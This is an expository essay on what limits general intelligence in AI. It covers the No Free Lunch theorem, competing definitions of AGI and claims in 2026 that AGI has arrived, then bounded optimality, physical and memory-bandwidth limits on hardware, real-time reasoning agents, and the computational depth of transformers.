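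The 1997 theorem works the same way. Suppose a searcher wants to find a point labeled 1 and checks one point at a time. It succeeds on the first try for four of the eight functions, on the second try for two, and on the third for one. The remaining function has no point labeled 1. These numbers are the same for every order of search, even if the searcher uses the labels it has seen to choose the next point.

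The result depends on giving all eight functions equal weight, and a little structure in the world is enough to make one learner better than another. If the world never produces 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, the two functions whose label changes twice, then Copy is right in four of the remaining six cases and Contrary in only two.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that the real world is highly structured. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter also use to weight environments. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million, however long the string is. The theorem's average is therefore almost entirely over patternless data, from which nobody could learn anything.

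Real data, unlike random data, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in a range of datasets, then used each network's predictions to compress those labels. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of images, the compressed labels and the network together took up less space than the original labels. This would be almost impossible with random labels. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained networks of the same design. Goldblum and colleagues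 conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can do well in many unrelated fields.

People collected these datasets because they hoped to predict something from them, so the datasets are hardly a fair sample of every problem one might face. But they are enough to answer this use of the theorem. No Free Lunch rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, which Hassabis had already conceded. It still allows a learner that does well on most of the problems this world presents.

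In another version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues say that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. Such training can also cause "negative transfer", where tasks compete for a network's capacity and performance falls. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given set of tasks.

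### Counting what a network can hold

The "tiny sliver" is easier to assess with numbers. A model's trillion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so they have 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings. If the architecture and the prompt are fixed and the output has no randomness, each setting computes one function.

An input of 44 bits, which is less than nine letters of text, can take 2⁴⁴ values, or about 1.76 × 10¹³. A function can answer yes or no for each value independently, so there are 2^(1.76 × 10¹³) possible functions. Even if every setting of the weights gave a different function, the model could represent no more than one in 2^(1.6 × 10¹²) of them. For 43-bit inputs, this count does not rule out the model representing every function, but each additional bit doubles the number of answers a function has to specify.

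A longer prompt barely helps, because at about 17 bits per token, a million tokens could add only 17 million bits of information about which function to compute, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the shortfall. A hard disk helps much more, because the full table of answers for any one of these functions fits in 2.2 terabytes. But the table for 270-bit inputs would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the same limit applies to any physical system, including a brain, once inputs are long enough.

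Few people would miss these functions. Almost all of them have no description much shorter than the complete table of 17.6 trillion answers, so anyone asking for one would have to supply most of the table. The functions people ask for usually have short descriptions. For example, "Is this 44-bit number prime?" completely describes a function in five words. The exceptions are large collections of unrelated facts. A file with 2,200 arbitrary yes-or-no facts about each of 8 billion people would be about this size, and some governments and advertisers would want it. But they would keep it in a database, and having to look up facts there would not make a system less intelligent, just as a librarian is not less intelligent for using a paper catalogue.

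A finite system can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, as LeCun and his co-authors say. But this is weak evidence that such a system is limited at useful tasks, because almost all possible functions are ones nobody could want.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument elsewhere in their paper, which is that some tasks are easy to describe but take an enormous amount of computation to perform. The rules of chess fit on a page, and "look ahead to the end of every possible game and choose the best move" is a complete method for perfect play, but no computer could finish the search. The paper cites proofs that standard planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case. Practical tasks such as scheduling, logistics and designing a molecule can run into the same difficulty. An agent that handles only a restricted kind of problem can often exploit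 the problem's structure and avoid the worst cases.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialized systems to reach it first, and argue that we should use different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

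Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins, using an architecture and training designed for that task. They also point to ecology, where a generalist species has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

The definition of SAI is oddly broad for an argument against generality. It includes "any task humans can do", which is at least as wide as the range in most definitions of AGI, and adds useful tasks beyond that. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid a contradiction by requiring only that the system can *adapt* to each task. But someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure how quickly it adapts, and they leave the meaning of "useful" to others. They object that nobody can assess some rival definitions, but SAI has the same problem until someone settles what counts as useful.

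Their prediction about specialists also has an exception. They doubt that one system could both fold laundry and match a specialist at folding proteins unless it specialises internally, for example by sending different inputs to different parts of the network, as many large models already do. If a single commercial model ever did both jobs superbly, LeCun could still call it a bundle of specialists even if Hassabis called it a generalist.

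### Four definitions and three hard cases

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do tasks or only learn them, and by which tasks count. Four of the definitions they discuss are particularly influential:

- Legg and Hutter (2007) measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- François Chollet (2019) measures "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise.
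- Morris and colleagues (2024) require a wide range of tasks and performance that matches or exceeds human levels. They grade systems on breadth and depth separately.
- Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require a system to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

Goldfeder and colleagues reject all four definitions. They judge those of Legg and Hutter and of Morris and colleagues infeasible for a finite system, and the other two inconsistent because human abilities are not truly general. Some of these verdicts look arbitrary. Their table lists OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work" twice, credited once to OpenAI and once to Morris and colleagues. They call it impossible to assess in one row and inconsistent in the other.

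Hard cases are a better test. The entries below are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| | Carlsen or a chess engine: which is more general? | A person who gains pencil and paper | A system that learns anything, but slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Carlsen, who does well in far more environments | Scores higher, if the paper counts as part of the agent | Scores well only where rewards still come late |
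| Chollet | Carlsen, who can pick up many more skills from modest practice | Little change, since paper adds memory more than speed of learning | Scores low, whatever it eventually learns |
| Morris and colleagues | Carlsen; the engine is superhuman but narrow | Depends on whether the test allows paper | Fails until it has learned enough, then passes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Carlsen | Depends on whether the test allows paper | Fails until it has learned enough, then passes |

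Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether he is "actually any good at chess", given that ordinary computers beat him. He is still more general than the engine under all four definitions, and we would expect a generalist to lose to a specialist. His losses show that human performance is a poor upper limit for AI, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of things.

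The pencil-and-paper example is a bigger problem for Hassabis. With enough paper, a person could carry out a chess engine's calculations by hand and play exactly the same moves. That person could play superb chess in the Turing-machine sense, but would lose every real game on time. If the engine examines 10 million positions per second and the person examines one per minute, reproducing one second of the engine's computation would take the person 19 years without sleep.

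The two sides disagree most about systems that learn slowly. A system that could master anything a person can, but needed a thousand years of practice for each skill, would be fully general by Hassabis's standard of "enough time and memory" and almost worthless by the standard of SAI. Today's language models have some of this problem. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) points out that they need vast amounts of data to reach human level on individual tasks, while people can learn from a few examples. Copying partly makes up for this, because a model has to learn a skill only once and its owners can then copy the weights to as many machines as they like. That makes slow learning practical for common tasks, but it doesn't help with a task that has only just come up.

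### Claims that AGI is already here

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's summary for the university, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since nobody demands these of a person. It doesn't require a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They set out three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They say the best models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

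The argument is strongest against people who hold machines to a standard no individual human could meet, and weaker on tasks humans find easy. Goldfeder and colleagues object that language alone is not enough, and mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of walking into an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Hawking couldn't have done that for most of his life, so the test is a poor definition of intelligence, though he did understand how kitchens work. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his co-authors for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating broad competence as evidence of agency or experience, and against concluding that models understand nothing because they predict the next token. The first warning affects Chen's claim only if general intelligence requires agency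 or experience.

Hassabis calls foundation models approximate Turing machines, but he doesn't think this makes them AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" it (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the highest levels of creativity, and listed learning from a few examples, continual learning and long-term memory among the gaps.

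Executives made bolder claims in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which was far less capable than later ones. On that reading, no test result could refute the claim yet.

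Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, are evidence of breadth. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. Since nobody tells the system the rules or the goal, the test comes closer to Chollet's idea of acquiring skills than an exam does. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and AGI Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as criteria for AGI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher scores cannot show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence if the available benchmarks don't cover them all.

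In November the argument moved on to superintelligence when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859, that he had developed with Claude. Two organisations that maintain software for checking proofs certified it within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive in all conditions, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one user who answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, and another who pointed out that driverless cars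 were already carrying passengers.

The proof is overwhelming evidence of depth in one field but much weaker evidence of breadth. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him. LeCun's comparison is more relevant because it concerns learning speed and the physical world, though the 20-hour figure makes the teenager seem a faster learner than they are.

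Ethan Mollick's claim in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, is the most useful of these because he defines AGI, which lets a reader tell what would change his conclusion. He takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and admits that this leaves out the physical world and most actual jobs. He gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a range of tasks, from reprogramming a small keyboard as a games console to launching a business, and concluded that it was "almost" AGI but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This conclusion rests on one person's trials.

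At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The weak point is the assumption that engineers need an adequate mathematical model of something before they can reproduce it, since they trained networks to write English without having such a model of the language.

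### Which disagreements are about words

Whether people are "general" depends mostly on what the word means. LeCun and Hassabis both accept that human abilities are finite and shaped by evolution, and that people can learn a remarkable variety of things. LeCun calls these abilities specialised compared with the range of all possible problems, while Hassabis calls them extremely general compared with what else exists in the known universe. Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in another sense for a century, to mean the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate has largely ignored their work.

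Much of the argument over whether AGI is here is also about what the term means. Chen and his co-authors require a system to do what individual humans can do, while Hassabis requires it to do everything humans can do, including what the greatest scientists and artists can. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second, so people who agree on what it can do may still disagree on whether it is AGI. Companies that sell the models add to the confusion by supplying many of the definitions, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes.

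LeCun and Hassabis disagree in substance about language models. LeCun says that training them will never lead to human-level intelligence, and that reaching it requires systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Hassabis thinks AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs" and has put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%. They are closer on the speed of learning. LeCun's side wants it to be the main measure of progress, and Hassabis lists it among the abilities still missing.

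Whether one system can match a team of specialists is also an empirical question. A fair test would train one model to both predict protein structures and do laundry, train a specialist for each task using the same total amount of data and computation, and compare the results. AlphaFold's success doesn't settle the question, because it shows only that a specialist did very well.

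## Hardware: the best program for a given machine

Hassabis's argument that a general system can learn anything computable assumes enough time, memory and data. A real machine has a fixed speed and memory, and its environment often changes while it is computing. On such a machine, a program that finds a fairly good answer quickly may achieve more than one that finds the best answer too late.

### Bounded optimality

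Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), turn this idea into a definition. They distinguish the agent function, the program and the machine. The agent function, as in Legg and Hutter's scheme, gives an action for each possible history. The program is the code that chooses the actions. The machine runs the program and completes only a limited number of instructions before the next observation arrives. If the program is still running then, the machine outputs no action or repeats the last one, and this counts as what the agent did.

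The same program can therefore produce different agent functions on different machines. An agent function is feasible on a machine if some program running on it produces the right actions at the right times. Computability is a much weaker requirement, because the program only has to produce the right actions eventually. Perfect chess is computable but not feasible, because a program that searched every possible game would lose on time on any personal computer. Russell and Subramanian complain that AI researchers had mostly studied programs of this kind, which might choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

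Working out how long to think before each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation also takes time, and it is often harder than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian instead compare whole programs. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l in L_M

Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. V(l, M, E) is the average score that program l earns on M across a set of environments E, weighted by each environment's probability. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, for example, can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Almost all are useless, but at least one has the best expected score in tournament chess, and that program is bounded-optimal. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, doesn't meet this standard, because the proof of its superiority doesn't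 count the time it spends trying out other programs.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules for making a decision. A rough rule takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, a middling rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and a careful rule takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it falls, the machine acts on the best answer it has finished, or earns nothing if it has none. They calculate the value of running all three rules in turn, and the same method gives the other values below.

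| Program | Average score | Average score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rough rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Middling rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Careful rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in turn | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The middling rule finishes in time in half of all cases, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The careful rule gives better answers but finishes in time in only three cases out of ten, so it scores lower, at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the careful rule scores clearly higher, so which program is better depends on the machine.

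Running several rules in turn can also work better than running one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that must read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. At six letters a minute, a sequence of neural networks, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. The simulation assumed a particular relationship between running time and accuracy, so the 7% is only an illustration.

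Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it, which is usually the hard part. Russell and Subramanian gave a proven method for constructing it, but only for simple machines that choose among ready-made rules. They also proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program on large problems when its machine is made faster by some fixed factor.

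Existing programs are probably far from the best their machines could run. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Much of this improvement came from new algorithms that the machines of 2012 could also have run.

### How far chips are from the limits of physics

Better hardware expands the set of feasible programs, and physics limits how far this can go. Genewein and colleagues list four such limits.

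- Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.
- Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is the energy equivalent of the computer's mass, mc², divided by Planck's constant h.
- The Bekenstein bound is the maximum information that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold, which is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π.
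- No signal travels faster than light.

The table compares these limits with Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip that draws about 1,000 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second. The comparison generously assumes that each operation processes and erases 100 bits, and that the chip and its casing weigh a kilogram.

| Limit | Value | Current technology |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit | About 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit, or 350,000 times the minimum |
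| Bremermann, for 1 kg | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second | About 10¹⁸ bits per second, or 10³² times slower |
| Bekenstein, for 1 kg within a radius of 10 cm | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits | About 1.5 × 10¹² bits of memory, or 10³⁰ times less |
| Speed of light | 30 cm per nanosecond | About 20 cm per nanosecond in optical fibre, or two-thirds of the limit |

Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound are calculated as if all of a computer's mass were usable energy, so no practical machine will come close to them. Landauer's principle would allow chips hundreds of thousands of times more efficient than today's. It applies only to computation that erases information, so a computer that could run every step backwards could in principle use even less energy. The speed of light is the only one of these limits that engineers have nearly reached.

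We can't learn much about particular feats from limits this distant. Suppose, for illustration, that simulating a human brain took 10²⁵ operations per second. With current chips, this would take a billion B200s and a terawatt of power, while the Landauer minimum for the same work is about 3 megawatts. Physics would therefore allow the simulation, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone could build the machine, or whether 10²⁵ is the right number.

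Genewein and colleagues also list limits from logic, complexity theory, measurement and the handling of matter. They similarly concede that all the limits on their list together do not easily settle whether a superintelligent system could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They are confident only that such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The limits that affect today's systems are much more ordinary, and the speed of computer memory is one of the most important.

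### The time it takes to read the weights

Each token that a language model writes has to pass through the network's layers in order. For every token, the chip must read the weights it uses from memory, because the small, fast stores beside its arithmetic units cannot hold them all. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. For the B200, it is about 8 terabytes.

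Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an open model with 1.05 trillion weights, of which only 52 billion are active for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts. At each step it uses four of its 128 experts, plus one that every token shares, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, on the website Mac4Ever, reports that the file takes up about 610 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per weight. The actual average is about 4.6 bits, because compressed files usually include scaling factors and some weights at higher precision.

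The 52 billion active weights therefore take up about 30 gigabytes. Each token requires reading them once, so a chip that reads 8,000 gigabytes per second could generate at most 265 tokens per second for one user. If every token used all the weights, the limit would be 13 tokens per second.

A single B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold the whole model. Mistral asks for four, which together read 32 terabytes per second and raise the ceiling to about 1,060 tokens per second. A real system would be a good deal slower, because the chips spend time exchanging results and must also read stored data about the earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.

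Using fewer bytes per weight should make a model run faster, and often does. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running the previous model, reports that a 4-bit version was significantly faster on the B200. On older chips that cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly, it saved memory but ran no faster than the 8-bit version. Bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed, but the actual speed may depend on something else.

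Software can also produce more than one token each time it reads the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three on average, its speed could almost triple. The gain is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model because different tokens may need different experts. NVIDIA expects this technique to speed up Mistral Large 3.

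### What batching changes

Serving one user leaves most of the chip idle. Each active weight takes part in about two operations per token, so a token needs around 100 billion operations. A B200 could perform enough operations for almost 100,000 tokens per second, but its memory can supply the weights fast enough for only 265.

Companies therefore process many requests in a batch. The chip reads a weight once and uses it for every request that needs it. In a network where every token uses every weight, doubling a small batch almost doubles the total output and hardly slows the response to each user.

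A mixture of experts behaves differently because each request may use different experts. If each request uses four of the 128 experts, picked at random, a batch of 64 will use about 87% of the experts at each step, so the chips have to read most of the model. The figures below are upper limits for Mistral Large 4 on four B200s, because they count only the time to read the weights.

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
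|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 GB | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 64 | 532 GB | 60 | 3,850 |
| 640 | 610 GB | 52 | 33,600 |

The first few dozen users slow each other down considerably. After that, the chips are reading nearly the whole model at every step, so adding users increases total output and slows each user only a little more. But the weights leave only about 160 gigabytes of memory free, or a quarter of a gigabyte for each of 640 users, so long conversations would force the company to use smaller batches.

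A company can therefore sell slow tokens cheaply or fast tokens at a higher price from the same four chips. At 60 tokens per second, a model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes 50 seconds to start its answer. That delay is acceptable for a legal question but too long for a car that must avoid a pedestrian. The limit depends on the design of the chip, the design of the model, and what users will pay, all of which can change.

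### Smaller machines and their batteries

A model running on the user's own device avoids the queue and the network, but has much less memory. Lautier points out that a MacBook Pro has at most 128 gigabytes and a Mac Studio 512, while the official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs 610. Other programmers have compressed it to between 233 and 378 gigabytes by using only 1 or 2 bits per weight. These versions would fit on the Mac Studio, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much quality they lose.

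Phones need far smaller models. A phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second could run a model with 3 billion 4-bit weights at up to 40 tokens per second. It could run Mistral Large 4, which has 52 billion active weights, at only two tokens per second, even if the whole model fitted in its memory.

Power also limits anything that moves. Four B200s draw about 4 kilowatts at full load, so a robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run them for half an hour if it used no energy to move. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.

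Batching also greatly reduces the energy used per token. If the four chips draw full power whatever they do, serving a single user at 1,060 tokens per second takes 3.8 joules per token, while a batch of 640 takes 0.12. The real difference is smaller, since idle circuits use less power. But a robot that carries its own large model still uses much more energy per token than a shared server would, because it usually has only one stream of observations to process and can't batch it with others.

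Power limits how many chips a data centre can run, and therefore how many copies of a model can run at once. A site with a gigawatt of power can run fewer than a million B200s, because cooling and networking also need electricity. Genewein and colleagues cite investment in power generation and gigawatt-scale sites as a reason to think computing could keep growing quickly until at least the end of the decade. Landauer's principle allows for far more efficient chips, so for now the supply of power depends mainly on construction and money.

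### Why distance matters

A robot could avoid carrying heavy chips by sending its camera images to a data centre, but distance adds a delay that faster chips cannot remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal between the robot and a data centre 3,000 kilometres away takes 15 milliseconds each way.

Suppose the robot reads its sensors every 20 milliseconds and needs a response to each reading before the next. Even if the data centre computes instantly, each response arrives at least 10 milliseconds too late. A straight beam through a vacuum would still take 20 milliseconds for the round trip, which leaves no time for computation. The data centre could still send 50 commands a second, but each would respond to a reading at least 30 milliseconds old. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 centimetres in that time.

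One remedy is to put the computer closer to the robot. If the calculation takes 10 milliseconds, the data centre can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, and in practice it must be nearer because routers and wireless links add delays. Alternatively, a small controller on the robot can handle balance and grip while the distant model selects which cup to pick up. The model can then take several seconds without the robot dropping anything.

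People take around 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, yet they can catch a ball because they predict where it will be and fast reflexes correct small errors. A delay of 30 milliseconds therefore doesn't rule out skilled movement unless the design depends on a fresh reply from far away for every small correction.

### Agents that have to think against the clock

Most tests of language-model agents hide delays, because the environment waits for the model to finish thinking. Zheng et al. (2025) argue in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* that this can systematically overrate slow planners. They advance their simulated rescue tasks by the number of frames that would have passed while the agent was thinking. At 30 frames per second, an agent that thinks for 4 seconds stands still for 120 frames while its surroundings change.

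*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in three games. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner. The game advances each time the agent has generated a set number of tokens, even if it hasn't chosen an action. In that case the player stands idle in Overcooked and keeps moving in the same direction in the other two games. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware.

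Wen and colleagues compared a reactive agent, which has to answer at every step, with a planning agent, which can reason through several steps and then carry out its plan. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and the planning agent used the related model R1, which reasons at length. A combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both at once, and the fast model can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

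| Agent | Easy to hard games | Low to high time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 to 0.15 | Roughly constant |
| Planning | | 0.92 to 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 to 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.58 |

With 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent was excellent. With 4,000, it almost always failed, because it was acting on an outdated picture of the game. In one run of Snake, it reasoned about a position the snake had already left and steered the snake into a wall. The reactive agent kept up with the game but fell into traps only a few moves away. R1 did worse than V3 when its reasoning was cut short to make it respond in time, scoring 0.01 against V3's 0.39.

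AgileThinker's results are similar to the mail sorter's, where a sequence of quick and slow networks also did better than a single network. But the mail sorter gained 7% with no extra hardware, while AgileThinker runs two models in parallel, so some of its advantage may come from more computation. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage held in tests timed with a real clock.

Wen and colleagues report a similar pattern for the commercial models they tried. The two DeepSeek models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models would probably score higher, but they also have to trade reasoning against speed. The time pressure in these tests was also mild compared with driving, where a person has to react within a second or two. At 60 tokens per second, the strictest setting of 4,000 tokens allows 67 seconds per step, and the most relaxed allows almost nine minutes.

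Later work tries to prepare the agent before the clock starts. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests the same agent on the same tasks under different clocks, to show when good decisions stop leading to good results. It also proposes a method in which a language model reasons and practises offline, then turns what it learns into guidance for a faster agent. The system checks each update before adopting it, and the language model is not used during the game.

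*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains a model on games that keep moving while it reasons, such as Frogger. During training, the model's reasoning includes new states of the game as they occur, so it doesn't keep planning from an old one. The time pressure starts low and rises gradually, which lets the model adapt strategies it learned when it had more time. Such training moves a system closer to the best program for its machine without changing the hardware.

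### Experiments that take as long as they take

In these games the environment changes too quickly for the agent, but in a laboratory it often changes too slowly, and even a very fast system has to wait for cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues list this as a limit. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather take as long as the real processes do, unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

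Suppose a research project needs 20 rounds of an experiment, and the design of each round depends on the results of the previous one. The cells take 3 days to grow, and people take a day to study the results and plan the next round, so the project lasts 80 days. If a system did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 60 days, which is only a third faster. Running many experiments in parallel would not help as long as each one depends on the last.

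By the same arithmetic, if waiting takes up a fraction w of a project's time, faster thinking can speed the project up by at most a factor of 1/w. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system should be at least ten times as fast as a large organisation of human experts. On a project with a fixed series of experiments, a system can be that fast only if waiting takes up at most a tenth of the original time.

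But an intelligent system might also need fewer experiments. It could choose more informative ones, or replace some with a good simulation, as AlphaFold has done for many measurements of protein shapes. If it needed only 5 rounds instead of 20, the project would take 15 days, more than five times as fast as before. To make it ten times as fast, the system would have to find the answer in two rounds.

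## Architecture: what a transformer can compute

A transformer's architecture fixes its number of layers, which limits how many calculations can build on one another before the model produces its next token. A faster chip finishes each pass through the network sooner but doesn't add steps to it. Theorists have worked out much of what a model can compute within this limit, and how far the limit is extended by chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers. It is less clear how much these theorems explain real models' mistakes.

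### Attention, layers and depth

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, and a small network then processes each position separately.

Attention is a weighted average. At each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector there. It then scores each available position by comparing the query with that position's key. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. The position receives the average of the values, weighted accordingly. In "The cup slid off the shelf and broke", the query at "broke" might give "cup" a score of 2 and "slid" and "shelf" scores of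 0. If only these three words were included, "cup" would get 79% of the weight and the other two about 11% each. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so with enough hardware, a million tokens take hardly more sequential steps than ten. This makes transformers quick to train on parallel chips. But each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so a model with 64 layers computes its next token in 64 rounds, however hard the question is.

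### A ball under one of five cups

Suppose someone hides a ball under the second of five cups in a row, then swaps the cups two at a time.

| Positions swapped | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position afterwards | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With chain of thought, a model can write the second row one number at a time. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap, so the thousandth step is no harder than the first.

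Without written steps, the model has to answer "3" as soon as it has read the list. If each layer followed the ball through one swap, a 64-layer model would run out of layers after 64 swaps. Combining neighbouring swaps takes fewer layers. The third and fourth swaps together move the cup in position 5 to position 1, the one in 4 to 5, and the one in 1 to 4. The model has to work this out for every position, because it hasn't yet computed where the ball will be when those swaps begin. One round of combining turns eight swaps into four rearrangements, a second round turns them into two, and a third leaves one, which takes position 2 to position 3.

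A thousand swaps need 10 rounds, and a million need 20. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can handle this whole family of tasks if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If each round took two layers, for example, 64 layers would be enough for about 4 billion swaps, far more than today's context windows can hold.

Some puzzles have shortcuts that work at any length. A light that starts off will be on after any odd number of switch flips, so counting the flips is enough. When cups are shuffled, the order of the moves also matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes a ball from 1 to 3, but the reverse order takes it from 1 to 2. Four cups still allow a shortcut, because their rearrangements break down into stages that each work much like counting. The rearrangements of five cups don't break down this way, and most researchers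 believe that no shortcut of fixed depth exists for them.

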